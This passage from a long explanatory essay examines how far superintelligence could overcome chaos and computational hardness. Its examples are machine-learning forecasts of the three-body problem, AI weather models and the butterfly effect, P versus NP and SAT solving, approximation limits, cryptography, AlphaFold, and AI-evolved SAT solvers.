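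The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticised the work in *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (Nautilus, 2019). They pointed out that the conventional solver had produced the solved examples, and that the network only filled in the gaps between them. With two starting numbers, 10,000 examples are equivalent to a 100 by 100 grid, which leaves only small gaps. The general problem has ten starting numbers, so a grid with the same spacing would need 10²⁰ examples. Generating them at the speed of the original 10,000 would take more than 270 trillion years.

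They also reported a complaint by the mathematician Jonathan Goodman that modern solvers are much faster than Brutus, the one Breen and colleagues used for comparison. Brutus calculates to far more decimal places than the network could match, so a fairer comparison would be with an ordinary solver that aimed for the network's accuracy. *Predicting the final states of binary-single scattering with machine learning* (Farhani Asl, Mota and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard solver needed about 100 seconds for 50,000 encounters, or two thousandths of a second each. The encounters and the computers were different, but this suggests that the 2019 network would have had little advantage over a solver running at that speed.

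Breen and colleagues claimed success only in predicting a chaotic system over a fixed, short interval, which chaos does not rule out. Another of Marcus and Davis's objections therefore goes too far, because it compares long-term prediction of a chaotic system to predicting random noise, which no algorithm can do.

### What researchers have done since

Six years later, Pereira, Tripa and colleagues were still working on the same restricted class of orbits in *Advancing Solutions for the Three-Body Problem Through Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025). They generated 30,000 simulations and trained their networks with a penalty for predictions that broke Newton's laws. With the penalty, the predicted motion followed the laws much more closely, but the predicted positions became slightly less accurate. In one typical case, the predictions stayed close to the true paths for about five time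 units and then broke down.

Other researchers use AI to assist a conventional solver. *A hybrid approach for solving the gravitational N-body problem* (2023) describes a program that uses a neural network to calculate some of the forces, checks the results and replaces the poor ones with a conventional calculation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Time-Stepping in the Chaotic Gravitational Three-Body Problem* (2025), a trained program chooses the size of each of the solver's time steps. Both methods aim to make the calculation more efficient, but they still need accurate starting data.

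Farhani Asl and colleagues went further towards the general problem by predicting the type of outcome instead of the exact paths. They simulated 5.8 million meetings between a binary and a single star, with widely varying masses, speeds and directions. Their programs predicted whether the binary would survive, swap a member, break up completely or form a temporary trio with the single star. The best programs were right 90 to 99% of the time, depending on the outcome, and the fastest were nearly 300 times faster than the solver. The mistakes clustered near the boundaries between outcomes, where small changes in the starting conditions matter most.

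These scores are less impressive than they look, because many of the simulated encounters were not very chaotic. The simulations also stopped after a fixed time, and almost a quarter ended as trios. Virtually all of these trios would later have broken up, so for them the programs were predicting an intermediate stage.

On new datasets, accuracy fell below 10%. Farhani Asl and colleagues blame chaos, gaps in the training data and the way they balanced the four outcomes during training. Chaos alone cannot explain this, since random guessing among four outcomes would be right 25% of the time. The programs had evidently learned rules that fit their training data but were wrong elsewhere. A simpler question may be easier to learn. In *Machine learning prediction of binary formation in three-body gravitational encounters* (Farhani Asl, 2026), a similar program predicted whether three stars would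 form a binary at all, and its accuracy did not collapse in the same way on new data.

### Better models or better measurements

Researchers often measure forecasts of chaos in Lyapunov times so they can compare fast systems with slow ones. Breen and colleagues estimated how quickly errors grew by comparing 4,000 pairs of almost identical starts. Their median figure implies a Lyapunov time of about 0.77 time units. The network's 3.9 time units are about five Lyapunov times, during which a small error grows roughly 160-fold. For the most sensitive tenth of the starts, the same interval is at least nine Lyapunov times, and errors grow about 7,000-fold.

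A forecast can fail because the starting data are wrong or because the model is wrong. Chaos magnifies both kinds of error, so the larger one mostly determines how far ahead the forecast stays accurate. Suppose the starting data are accurate to one part in a million, but the model introduces an error of one part in a thousand at the outset. Reducing the model's error to one part in a million extends the forecast by about seven Lyapunov times. Improving the model further adds little unless the measurements improve too.

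Newton's laws are already an excellent model for three bodies. A solver given starting positions accurate to one part in a million could keep the error below a tenth for about 11.5 Lyapunov times, more than twice the interval the network covered. The network was faster, but it did not extend the prediction horizon.

Learned models could help predict a system further ahead when nobody knows its equations. In reservoir computing, a program feeds a record of the system's past into a large network with fixed connections, and learns only how to combine the network's outputs into a forecast. Jaideep Pathak and colleagues applied this method to large chaotic systems in 2018. Such a program can make up for a missing model, but it cannot add precision that the original measurements lacked. Pereira and colleagues note that others have proposed reservoir computing for the three-body problem without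 publishing enough results to show how well it works.

A program can sometimes improve the starting data as well, by working out which path best fits a series of observations. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Discovering Periodic Orbits in the Gravitational Three-Body Problem* (2026) describes networks that recovered periodic orbits, in which the bodies repeat the same motion forever, from a few noisy observations and no starting conditions. Some of the orbits belonged to families absent from the training data. Periodic orbits are an especially favourable case, though, because most three-body motion never repeats.

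### Will the planets stay in their orbits?

Some long-term facts about three bodies do not depend on their exact paths. In the 1870s the American astronomer George William Hill studied the simplified case that Poincaré later used, in which the third body is too light to disturb the other two. Kol explains that a quantity similar to energy stays constant as the light body moves, and that this keeps it out of certain regions. If the region it can reach is closed, it will never leave, however complicated its motion becomes. A moon can therefore be certain never to escape its planet even if nobody can predict where the moon will be.

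No such guarantee covers the whole solar system. Laplace and his colleague Joseph-Louis Lagrange showed in the 1770s that the sizes of the planets' orbits are stable, but their result was approximate. In the 1950s and 1960s, Andrey Kolmogorov, Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser proved that when a small disturbance acts on an orderly system, most of the orderly motions survive. There can be exceptions, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the real planets' motions are among them.

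Astronomers cannot determine whether the planets will stay in their orbits for five billion years by calculating their exact paths. If the solar system's Lyapunov time is about 5 million years, then five billion years is 1,000 Lyapunov times. A starting error would grow by a factor of about 10⁴³⁴, and no measurement could be precise enough to compensate for that. Astronomers can instead run many simulations from slightly different starting positions, all consistent with the observations, and count how often a planet collides with something or escapes. This gives them a probability that the planets will stay in their orbits.

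Machine learning can reduce the computation such estimates need. Farhani Asl and colleagues cite a 2024 program by Neto that learned from 100,000 simulations of a simplified three-body problem and classified orbits as stable or unstable with more than 98% accuracy. The significance of that figure depends on how many of the orbits were stable. If 98% were, a program that always answered "stable" would do about as well.

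A superintelligence could refine these odds by measuring the planets more accurately, which would rule out some possible starting positions. It might also find a new quantity like Hill's that guarantees safety in more cases. But if both safe and disastrous futures were still consistent with the best possible measurements, even a superintelligence could only give a probability.

### When the odds themselves change

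Predicted odds are useful only if they are reliable. Heninger and Johnson identify two kinds of chaos in which they can be unreliable. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably over time, and in multistable chaos, they depend on how the system starts.

A hypothetical machine prints red and black dots. In one mode 30% of the dots are red, in the other 70% are, and chaos inside the machine changes the mode every few months. Someone who watches for a week can estimate the current odds well, but the estimate will fail after the next change, and nobody knows when that will come. A hundred-year record would restore some predictability by showing how long each mode usually lasts and how common red is overall. It would help much less if the machine kept entering new modes.

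The regular islands of the three-body problem pose a milder version of this difficulty, since the odds there also depend on the starting conditions. Astronomers can deal with them because they know the laws of motion and can simulate a million three-body systems. When the laws are unknown, a forecaster has only past observations, and a program trained on them may fail on new data as badly as Farhani Asl and colleagues' program did.

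Unreliable statistics also make it harder to simplify a system. If the small-scale motion is chaotic but its statistics are steady, a modeller can often replace the details with averages and predict the large-scale behaviour. Heninger and Johnson argue that this fails when the statistics change over time or depend on the starting conditions, because no single set of averages is right.

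## Weather forecasting as a test case

Weather is a good test of how much further ahead a new kind of forecaster can predict. The atmosphere is probably the chaotic system that people have worked hardest to predict, and in the past few years meteorologists have gained AI models that forecast by a quite different method from the older ones.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

In classical physics, a forecaster with good enough measurements could predict any number of a pinball's bounces. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz thought the atmosphere was harder to predict. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that some fluids obey fixed laws but look to any observer as if they did not. In such a fluid, any initial error, however small, would ruin the forecast within a limited time.

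The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Errors double faster in the smaller motions, and they spread from there to the larger ones. Suppose errors need one day to spread from motions 200 kilometres across to motions 400 kilometres across, and each step between smaller sizes takes 63% as long as the step above it. An error that starts in the tiniest motions then needs

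1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + … ≈ 2.7 days

to reach 400 kilometres. The one day is only an illustration, but the 63% follows from a standard theory of turbulence, in which the time an eddy takes to turn over shrinks by a factor of 2^(2/3) when its size halves. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of everything larger than 400 metres would get nearly all of the 2.7 days. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add less than 40 minutes. If every step took a full day, as in simple chaos, the same ten steps would give ten days, and each further halving would add another.

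The predictability horizon is finite only if small motions in the atmosphere have enough energy. Leung's *Finite or infinite predictability horizon?* explains that Lorenz expected the horizon to be infinite if energy fell off steeply enough from large motions to small ones, though he did not calculate that case. In the real atmosphere, energy falls off steeply down to motions about 400 kilometres in size and more gently below that. The smaller motions, including thunderstorms, should therefore make the horizon finite.

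*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how this happens in detailed simulations. Tiny errors grow fastest where rising air forms clouds and rain, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds no longer match those in an undisturbed simulation. The differences then spread outwards, and after about two weeks they have changed even the largest weather patterns. Selz and Craig reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this process, as distinct from ordinary chaos.

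Meteorologists accept Lorenz's theory more readily than the model behind it. According to Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion*, the main objection is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results that assume energy falls more gradually from larger to smaller motions, even for motions the size of whole weather systems.

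### Estimates of the limit

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

Later researchers distinguish a practical limit, which is how far ahead forecasts are useful with present measurements and models, from an intrinsic limit that no forecaster could pass. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated both with two very detailed global models, the 9-kilometre model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and an American model with a 3-kilometre grid. In the American experiments, they ran the model from almost identical starting states and watched the forecasts diverge.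 According to a summary by Penn State, Zhang's university, forecasts for the middle latitudes were reliable for nine or ten days, new technology might add four or five more, and the limit was about two weeks.

Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the method used by Zhang's team. In *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), Zhang's team say that five extra days is the best case and would require a nearly perfect model and starting errors a tenth of their present size. Other estimates are somewhat longer. Vonich and Hakim cite simulations in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

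Lorenz's argument also begins to matter in practice at roughly a tenfold improvement in measurement. The initial errors in today's forecasts are large enough to grow exponentially, doubling in about a day, so cutting them tenfold should extend the forecast by a little over three days. Selz and Craig estimate that below about a tenth of today's uncertainty, errors grow faster than this. Further improvements would then add less and less.

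Nobody can check the intrinsic limit directly. As Selz and Craig pointed out in an earlier paper, that would require a second Earth, identical to ours except for one tiny disturbance. Every estimate therefore depends on how well a model simulates the real atmosphere.

### How an AI weather model works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of fluid motion in short time steps, using rough formulas for anything smaller than a box. An AI model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

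The version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used was trained on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Its input is two snapshots of the atmosphere taken six hours apart. Each snapshot gives temperature, humidity, wind and other quantities at 13 levels and near the ground, on a grid with points one degree apart, for about 5.4 million numbers in all. Its output is a forecast of the same quantities six hours later. Training adjusted the model's 37 million parameters to reduce the squared difference between this forecast and what happened. To forecast ten days ahead, GraphCast runs 40 times, using the output of each run as input to the next.

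Training on squared error tends to produce blurred forecasts. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, a blurred average of the two paths scores better than a sharp forecast of the wrong one. Newer systems, including Google's GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS, instead produce many sharp forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations for large motions and uses a neural network for small ones.

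These systems have not replaced physics-based modelling altogether. ECMWF makes ERA5 by combining observations with a physics-based model, and similar methods supply the starting state for each new forecast.

### Skill, lead time and cost

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that AI models have beaten the best physics-based models on standard scores for forecasts up to ten days ahead, and that once trained they run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast.

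The margin in accuracy can be small. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared Huawei's Pangu-Weather with ICON, a German physics-based model. Three days ahead, the typical error in the west-to-east wind high in the atmosphere was between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second for every version they ran, with Pangu-Weather marginally the best. The difference in cost was much larger. Dividing the computing time they report by the number of forecasts gives:

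| Model | Grid spacing | Processor-core hours per three-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | about 28 km | 0.3 |
| ICON | 20 km | 58 |
| ICON | 2.5 km | 260,000 |

On ordinary processors, then, Pangu-Weather needed about 1/180 as much computing as a physics-based model with a similar grid. These figures exclude the computing used to train it.

AI models have not clearly extended the useful range of forecasts. Meteorologists often call a forecast skilful as long as its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather was skilful for 9.3 days by this standard. Penn State's 2019 figure for reliable forecasts was nine or ten days, though it may reflect a different standard.

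Averages can also hide failures in the cases people care about most. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models failed to forecast unprecedented extremes, including one from 2026 in which physics-based models did better on record-breaking weather.

### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig tested whether an AI model would reproduce the explosive growth of tiny errors. They took ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere on 26 June 2021 and added small disturbances to create many slightly different starting states. In one experiment the disturbances were as large as the real uncertainty in that estimate, and in another they were a thousand times smaller. They measured how far the winds in the forecasts spread apart over three days.

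With realistic disturbances, Pangu-Weather and ICON roughly agreed. With tiny disturbances, the spread in ICON grew rapidly within hours, but the spread in Pangu-Weather grew about as slowly as it had with realistic ones. After three days, the variance of the winds was about 100,000 times smaller in Pangu-Weather than in ICON. If the atmosphere behaved as it does in Pangu-Weather, better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely, as in simple chaos.

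Selz and Craig blamed the training data. Reconstructions of past weather contain errors far larger than the tiny disturbances, so a network trained on them has no examples of how one grows. In a 2026 paper, they tested six AI models, including GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Several showed rapid early growth, but it came from numerical noise, not storms. In two of them, this growth vanished when the researchers switched from graphics chips to ordinary processors.

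Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the problem to coarse-graining. They used equations with 8 slow variables representing large weather patterns and 256 fast ones representing small motions. A network trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables missed the butterfly effect. A network of the same design trained on everything reproduced something like it, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. In a version that advances one hour at a time instead of 24, tiny errors grew much faster, and forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Part of that drop may simply be because the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up.

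On this account, AI models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions but not how those motions magnify errors. This is useful while starting errors are as large as they are now, but it means that slow error growth in an AI model is poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. In the simplified equations, where the researchers knew the correct answer, errors in the network trained on coarse data grew at about an eighth of the correct rate.

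### Thirty days of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked whether a better starting state could carry a forecast past two weeks. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Start GraphCast from the ERA5 record for a past date and run a forecast.
2. Compare the forecast with the weather that followed.
3. Calculate how each number in the starting state affected the error, and change the numbers slightly to reduce it.
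4. Repeat many times, gradually extending the comparison to later days.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, fitting the first 14 days. The error ten days ahead fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days. These forecasts stayed above the 0.6 standard for 27.5 days and had detectable skill until day 33.

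No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the procedure uses data on the weather it is predicting. All 27.5 days fall inside the 32 days that Vonich and Hakim used to adjust the starting state. The forecasts fitted to 14 days are more informative, since they kept some skill until about day 30. But the fitting had kept them close to the real weather for the first two weeks, and after that their errors grew much as they do in an ordinary forecast. One would expect about the same two further weeks of fading skill from a good forecast that began on day 14.

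Vonich and Hakim argue that if small motions made the weather unpredictable after two weeks, a model without those motions should not be able to follow the real atmosphere for a month from any starting state. Because some starting states do allow this, they suggest that small errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly. They do not claim to have a method for real forecasts.

The argument fails if the adjustments mainly compensate for GraphCast's own faults. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the 732 adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. At four days, where the benefit was greatest, Pangu-Weather's error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the adjustments do seem to correct real errors in the starting states. On average they strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. But adding this average correction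 to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2% over 30 days. Nearly all the benefit came from adjustments specific to each date, which the researchers could find only from the weather that followed.

Vonich and Hakim's own follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens the case further. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again separately for each date and with hindsight. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. A large improvement from adjusting the starting state therefore doesn't show that the new state is closer to the truth. When they adjusted GraphCast differently for each day of the forecast, the reduction rose to 87%, though they suspect some of this was overfitting, or tailoring the model to one stretch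 of weather. They write that the result "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day forecasts.

They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The new starting states alone then reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, while the reduction for Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. More than half of GraphCast's original gain therefore depended on changes that did not help Pangu-Weather. Some of the remaining gain may come from real corrections to the starting state, but some could come from offsetting faults that both models share.

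### Where the improvement came from

AI forecasting depends on models, data and computing, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the progress came from each. Selz and Craig note that before AI, forecasts improved for 50 years through better estimates of the starting state and better models. The recent gains in accuracy come mostly from better use of old measurements. They do not require better measurements of today's weather, because AI and physics-based systems can start from the same estimate, as they did in Selz and Craig's tests.

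Experts had doubted this was possible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from past data would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but the AI models needed only about 40. The estimate assumed a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and see what followed. Neural networks avoid this limit because they learn general rules from many different days and can apply what happened in one region to another.

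Cheaper computing has so far lowered the cost of forecasts more than it has extended how far ahead they reach. It lets forecasters run far more simulations and estimate the odds of rare events, provided errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere. By itself, it does not reduce uncertainty about the atmosphere's starting state.

The accepted limit is therefore still about two weeks, although it rests on simulations and could be wrong. If Zhang and colleagues are right, even a nearly perfect model with starting errors a tenth as large would extend useful forecasts of daily weather only from nine or ten days to about fifteen. A superintelligence would have to get much of that improvement from better observations, and it would gain little from improving them further.

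## Computationally hard problems and how they are solved in practice

A delivery driver with a complete map lacks only a fast enough way to find the shortest route through all the stops, whereas weather forecasters mainly lack information. Computer scientists have shown that a fast method for any one of thousands of problems like the driver's would give a fast method for all the others.

### P, NP and a puzzle with three switches

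Suppose a panel has three switches and four rules:

1. At least one switch is on.
2. Switch 1 is off or switch 2 is on.
3. Switch 2 is off or switch 3 is on.
4. Switch 3 is off or switch 1 is on.

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Here, only one of the eight settings does, the one with all three switches on. Anyone can check a proposed setting by reading through the rules once, even if there are thousands. Finding one that works may take far longer, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings. If a fifth rule required at least one switch to be off, no setting would work. For a large puzzle with no solution, there might be no short proof that none exists.

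P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, such as a working setting of the switches. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved that NP contains anything else, but almost all computer scientists believe it does, which they write as P ≠ NP.

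A reduction translates one problem into another. We can translate the switch puzzle into a card problem by writing each way of obeying each rule on its own card. Rule 1 gives three cards ("switch 1 on", "switch 2 on" and "switch 3 on") and the other three rules give two each, for a total of nine. Two cards clash if they come from the same rule or give opposite instructions for the same switch. The puzzle has a solution exactly when we can pick four cards that do not clash. A fast way to solve the card problem would therefore give a fast way to solve switch puzzles, so the card problem, which computer scientists call independent set, is at least as hard as SAT.

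A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of on/off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list, is NP-hard (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*). The problem is still NP-hard when no rule mentions more than three switches, a version called 3-SAT, but there is a fast method for solving it when no rule mentions more than two.

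### What P ≠ NP would rule out

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. This is why Adams hopes to build "boxes that no intelligence can escape" out of hard problems.

The conjecture that P ≠ NP concerns only polynomial growth, which is not the same as practical speed. A method that needs *n*¹⁰ steps is polynomial, but at a billion steps a second it would take more than 3,000 years to solve a problem of size 100. A method that needs 1.1ⁿ steps is exponential, yet it would solve the same problem in fewer than 14,000 steps and would stay faster until *n* reached about 685. P ≠ NP also does not imply that NP-hard problems take exponential time, because some growth rates, such as 2 to the power √*n*, lie between polynomial and exponential.

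A solver that tries every setting of the switches takes twice as long with each added switch, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more.

### Typical cases and special structure

Modern SAT solvers rarely try every setting. They guess the position of one switch, follow what the rules then force, and add a new rule when they reach a contradiction. In the three-switch puzzle, suppose the solver guesses that switch 1 is off. Rule 4 then forces switch 3 off, and rule 3 forces switch 2 off, which breaks rule 1. The solver adds the rule that switch 1 must be on, which eliminates four of the eight settings. Rule 2 then turns on switch 2, and rule 3 turns on switch 3, which solves the puzzle. In a large puzzle, a single learned rule can eliminate an enormous number of settings.

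How well this works depends on the instance. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives a threshold for random 3-SAT puzzles of about 4.26 rules per switch. Almost all large random puzzles below this threshold have a solution, and almost none above it do. The hardest random puzzles tend to lie near the threshold, because those well below it usually have many solutions and contradictions turn up sooner in those well above it.

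Puzzles from real tasks often have structure that random ones lack. Dias and Lima imagine 100 switches in two groups of 50, where no rule involves switches from both groups. A solver can count the good settings for each group separately and multiply the two counts. It tries 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰, about 560 trillion times fewer. Few real puzzles split so cleanly, but many have parts with only a few links between them.

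Gwern quotes a case in which a program turned a planning task about satellites into a SAT puzzle with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million rules. The program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to take back a guess. Yet random puzzles with fewer than a thousand variables can defeat the best solvers, so size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. A more intelligent solver should gain most on puzzles with structure that nobody has yet learned to exploit, and a random puzzle near the threshold may have no structure to exploit.

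### Randomness and approximation

Random choices can also reduce the work. In 1999 the computer scientist Uwe Schöning published a very simple method for 3-SAT:

1. Start from a random setting of the *n* switches.
2. Find a broken rule, choose one of its switches at random and flip it.
3. Repeat this 3*n* times. If no solution has turned up, start again from a new random setting.

At least one switch in the broken rule must be set differently in any given solution, so each flip has at least a one in three chance of bringing the setting closer to that solution. Schöning showed that each fresh start succeeds with a probability of roughly (3/4)ⁿ. For 100 switches this means a few trillion starts, compared with about 10³⁰ settings to try one by one. With this method, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle about 24 more switches, rather than the ten it would gain by trying every setting.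 The method can never prove that no solution exists, but more starts can make the chance of missing one as small as desired. The running time still grows exponentially, and most computer scientists doubt that random choices could ever make it polynomial.

A more powerful way around computational hardness is to accept an answer that is nearly the best. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but Gwern reports that researchers have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities, for which the number of possible orders has more than 386,000 digits. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, researchers had by 2007 found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, or less than 5 extra kilometres in every 10,000. They can bound the gap without knowing the shortest tour because they can prove that no tour is shorter than a certain length.

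A better solver could therefore barely shorten the world tour, because the best tour researchers have found is already close to the shortest possible. This is common in route planning, and it weakens both sides' favourite examples. The problem's hardness hasn't stopped people from solving it well, but a superintelligence couldn't do much better than they have.

### Where approximation stops working

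Some NP-hard problems are hard even to approximate. In Max-3SAT, the aim is to set a group of on/off switches so that they satisfy as many rules as possible. Suppose each rule involves exactly three different switches and is broken only if all three are in the wrong position. A random setting breaks a given rule one time in eight, so random guessing satisfies 7/8 of the rules on average.

The Swedish computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement over 7/8, however small, is NP-hard, even when some setting obeys every rule. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can do it, so even a superintelligence could guarantee hardly more in polynomial time than someone who sets the switches by tossing a coin.

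Other NP-hard problems differ widely in how closely a fast method can approach the best answer:

| Problem | Best guarantee from a polynomial method, if P ≠ NP |
|---|---|
| Packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit | As close to the best as one likes |
| Travelling salesman on a flat map | As close to the best as one likes |
| Max-3SAT with exactly three switches per rule | 7/8 of the rules |
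| Travelling salesman with arbitrary distances between cities | No fixed multiple of the shortest tour |

Adams's examples of hard problems, bag-packing, SAT and the travelling salesman, are all NP-hard to solve exactly. The table shows that they differ much more in difficulty when a nearly perfect answer is enough. Håstad's theorem also limits only what an algorithm can guarantee. On real puzzles, solvers usually satisfy far more than 7/8 of the rules, for the same reasons that they can often solve SAT exactly.

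### Cryptography and quantum computers

Cryptographers need problems that are hard to solve for most keys, and NP-hardness doesn't guarantee this because it concerns the worst case. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a code based on a version of the bag-packing problem. The general problem is NP-hard, but their keys were easy instances disguised as hard ones, and Adi Shamir found a way to solve them a few years later.

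The codes that protect much of the internet rely on problems that seem hard for almost every key. One such problem is recovering two randomly chosen prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, from their product. Most experts doubt that this factoring problem is NP-hard, and nobody has proved that it is hard at all, but decades of effort have not produced a fast method for ordinary computers. Cryptography is thus the best evidence that people can deliberately create problems that obstruct a cleverer opponent. It doesn't show that natural problems are as hard, since nobody chose the hardest cases for most of them.

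Quantum computers would help much more with some hard problems than with others. Factoring is the clearest case of a problem that becomes easy on a different kind of machine. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method by which a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, which would break codes that rely on factoring being hard.

The known gain for NP-hard problems is much smaller. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum method searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps, so 2⁸⁰ settings would take roughly 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion. This doubles the number of switches a solver can handle, but the number of steps still grows exponentially as switches are added. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method can do better than Grover's if the search has no structure to exploit. Cryptographers have therefore designed new codes around problems that no known quantum method solves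 quickly.

### Why AlphaFold can predict proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

A simplified model of protein folding treats the protein as a chain of beads on a grid, some of which repel water. The best fold is the one with the most contacts between water-repelling beads. In 1998, one group of researchers proved that finding this fold is NP-hard on flat grids, and another proved the same for three-dimensional grids.

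AlphaFold nevertheless predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. In a 2020 contest, the organisers gave teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100, and a prediction that scores 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

This does not contradict the proofs, which cover every possible chain, including ones that no organism has ever made. Evolution favours proteins that fold quickly and reliably, because a protein that gets stuck in the wrong shape is useless to the cell and may harm it. Natural proteins are therefore a heavily selected set of easy instances. If a chain's best fold were hard to find, the chain itself would probably not reach it, so biologists would have no reason to predict that fold.

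AlphaFold also uses more information than the sequence of the protein it is predicting. It was trained on roughly 170,000 known structures, and it compares each new protein with related ones from other species. If two distant positions on the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein. A calculation based only on the forces between atoms would not include this information.

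AlphaFold solved the problem of predicting a typical shape for proteins like those already known. AlphaFold 2 was less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and it did not describe the path by which a protein folds. Many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, and others switch between several shapes, which a single static prediction cannot capture. People who design new proteins can avoid some of these difficulties because they can choose sequences that fold easily, whereas cryptographers deliberately choose problems that are hard to solve.

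Protein folding supports the optimists in one important way, because a theorem about hardness turned out to be a bad guide to what AI could do. But they cannot assume that AI will solve other hard problems in the same way. Evolution had selected proteins for foldability over billions of years, and laboratories had spent decades measuring the structures that AlphaFold learned from.

### Better solvers written by AI

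AI systems have recently begun to improve the methods people use on hard problems. Yu and colleagues built SATLUTION, in which AI agents rewrite entire SAT solvers. One Claude model plans a change and another edits the code, which is tens of thousands of lines long. A cluster of 800 processor nodes tests the new solver on 400 puzzles from the 2024 SAT Competition, and automatic checks discard solvers that give wrong answers. The agents started from five existing solvers and went through 70 rounds of changes and tests.

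Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting solvers on puzzles from the 2025 competition, which the agents had not used. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per puzzle, SATLUTION's best three solvers solved 347, 345 and 344, while the competition's winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331. Yu and colleagues ran all five solvers themselves, on hardware that seems to have been slightly faster than the organisers', since the winner had solved 327 in the official contest.

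The best evolved solver therefore solved about 4% more puzzles than the winner. That is a real advantage after decades of tuning by experts, but it doesn't change how the worst-case running time grows. People also supplied much of the guidance, and agents that began without a set of human-written rules consistently did worse. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) reports a similar kind of gain. The widely used Z3 solver's time score improved by 11% after a language model modified it.

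Other researchers have used AI to find new limits. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best, helped prove that certain approximations are NP-hard. One of the problems, MAX-3-CUT, is to divide the points of a network into three groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. The proof needs a gadget, a small network that stands in for one rule of a problem already known to be hard, much as a few cards stood in for each rule about switches. AlphaEvolve soon found a good gadget with 9 variables. For four groups, it had to search gadgets with up to 19 variables, which took much longer and required a very fast program to check each candidate. If P ≠ NP, the limits proved this way apply to future AI systems as well as to people.

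### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

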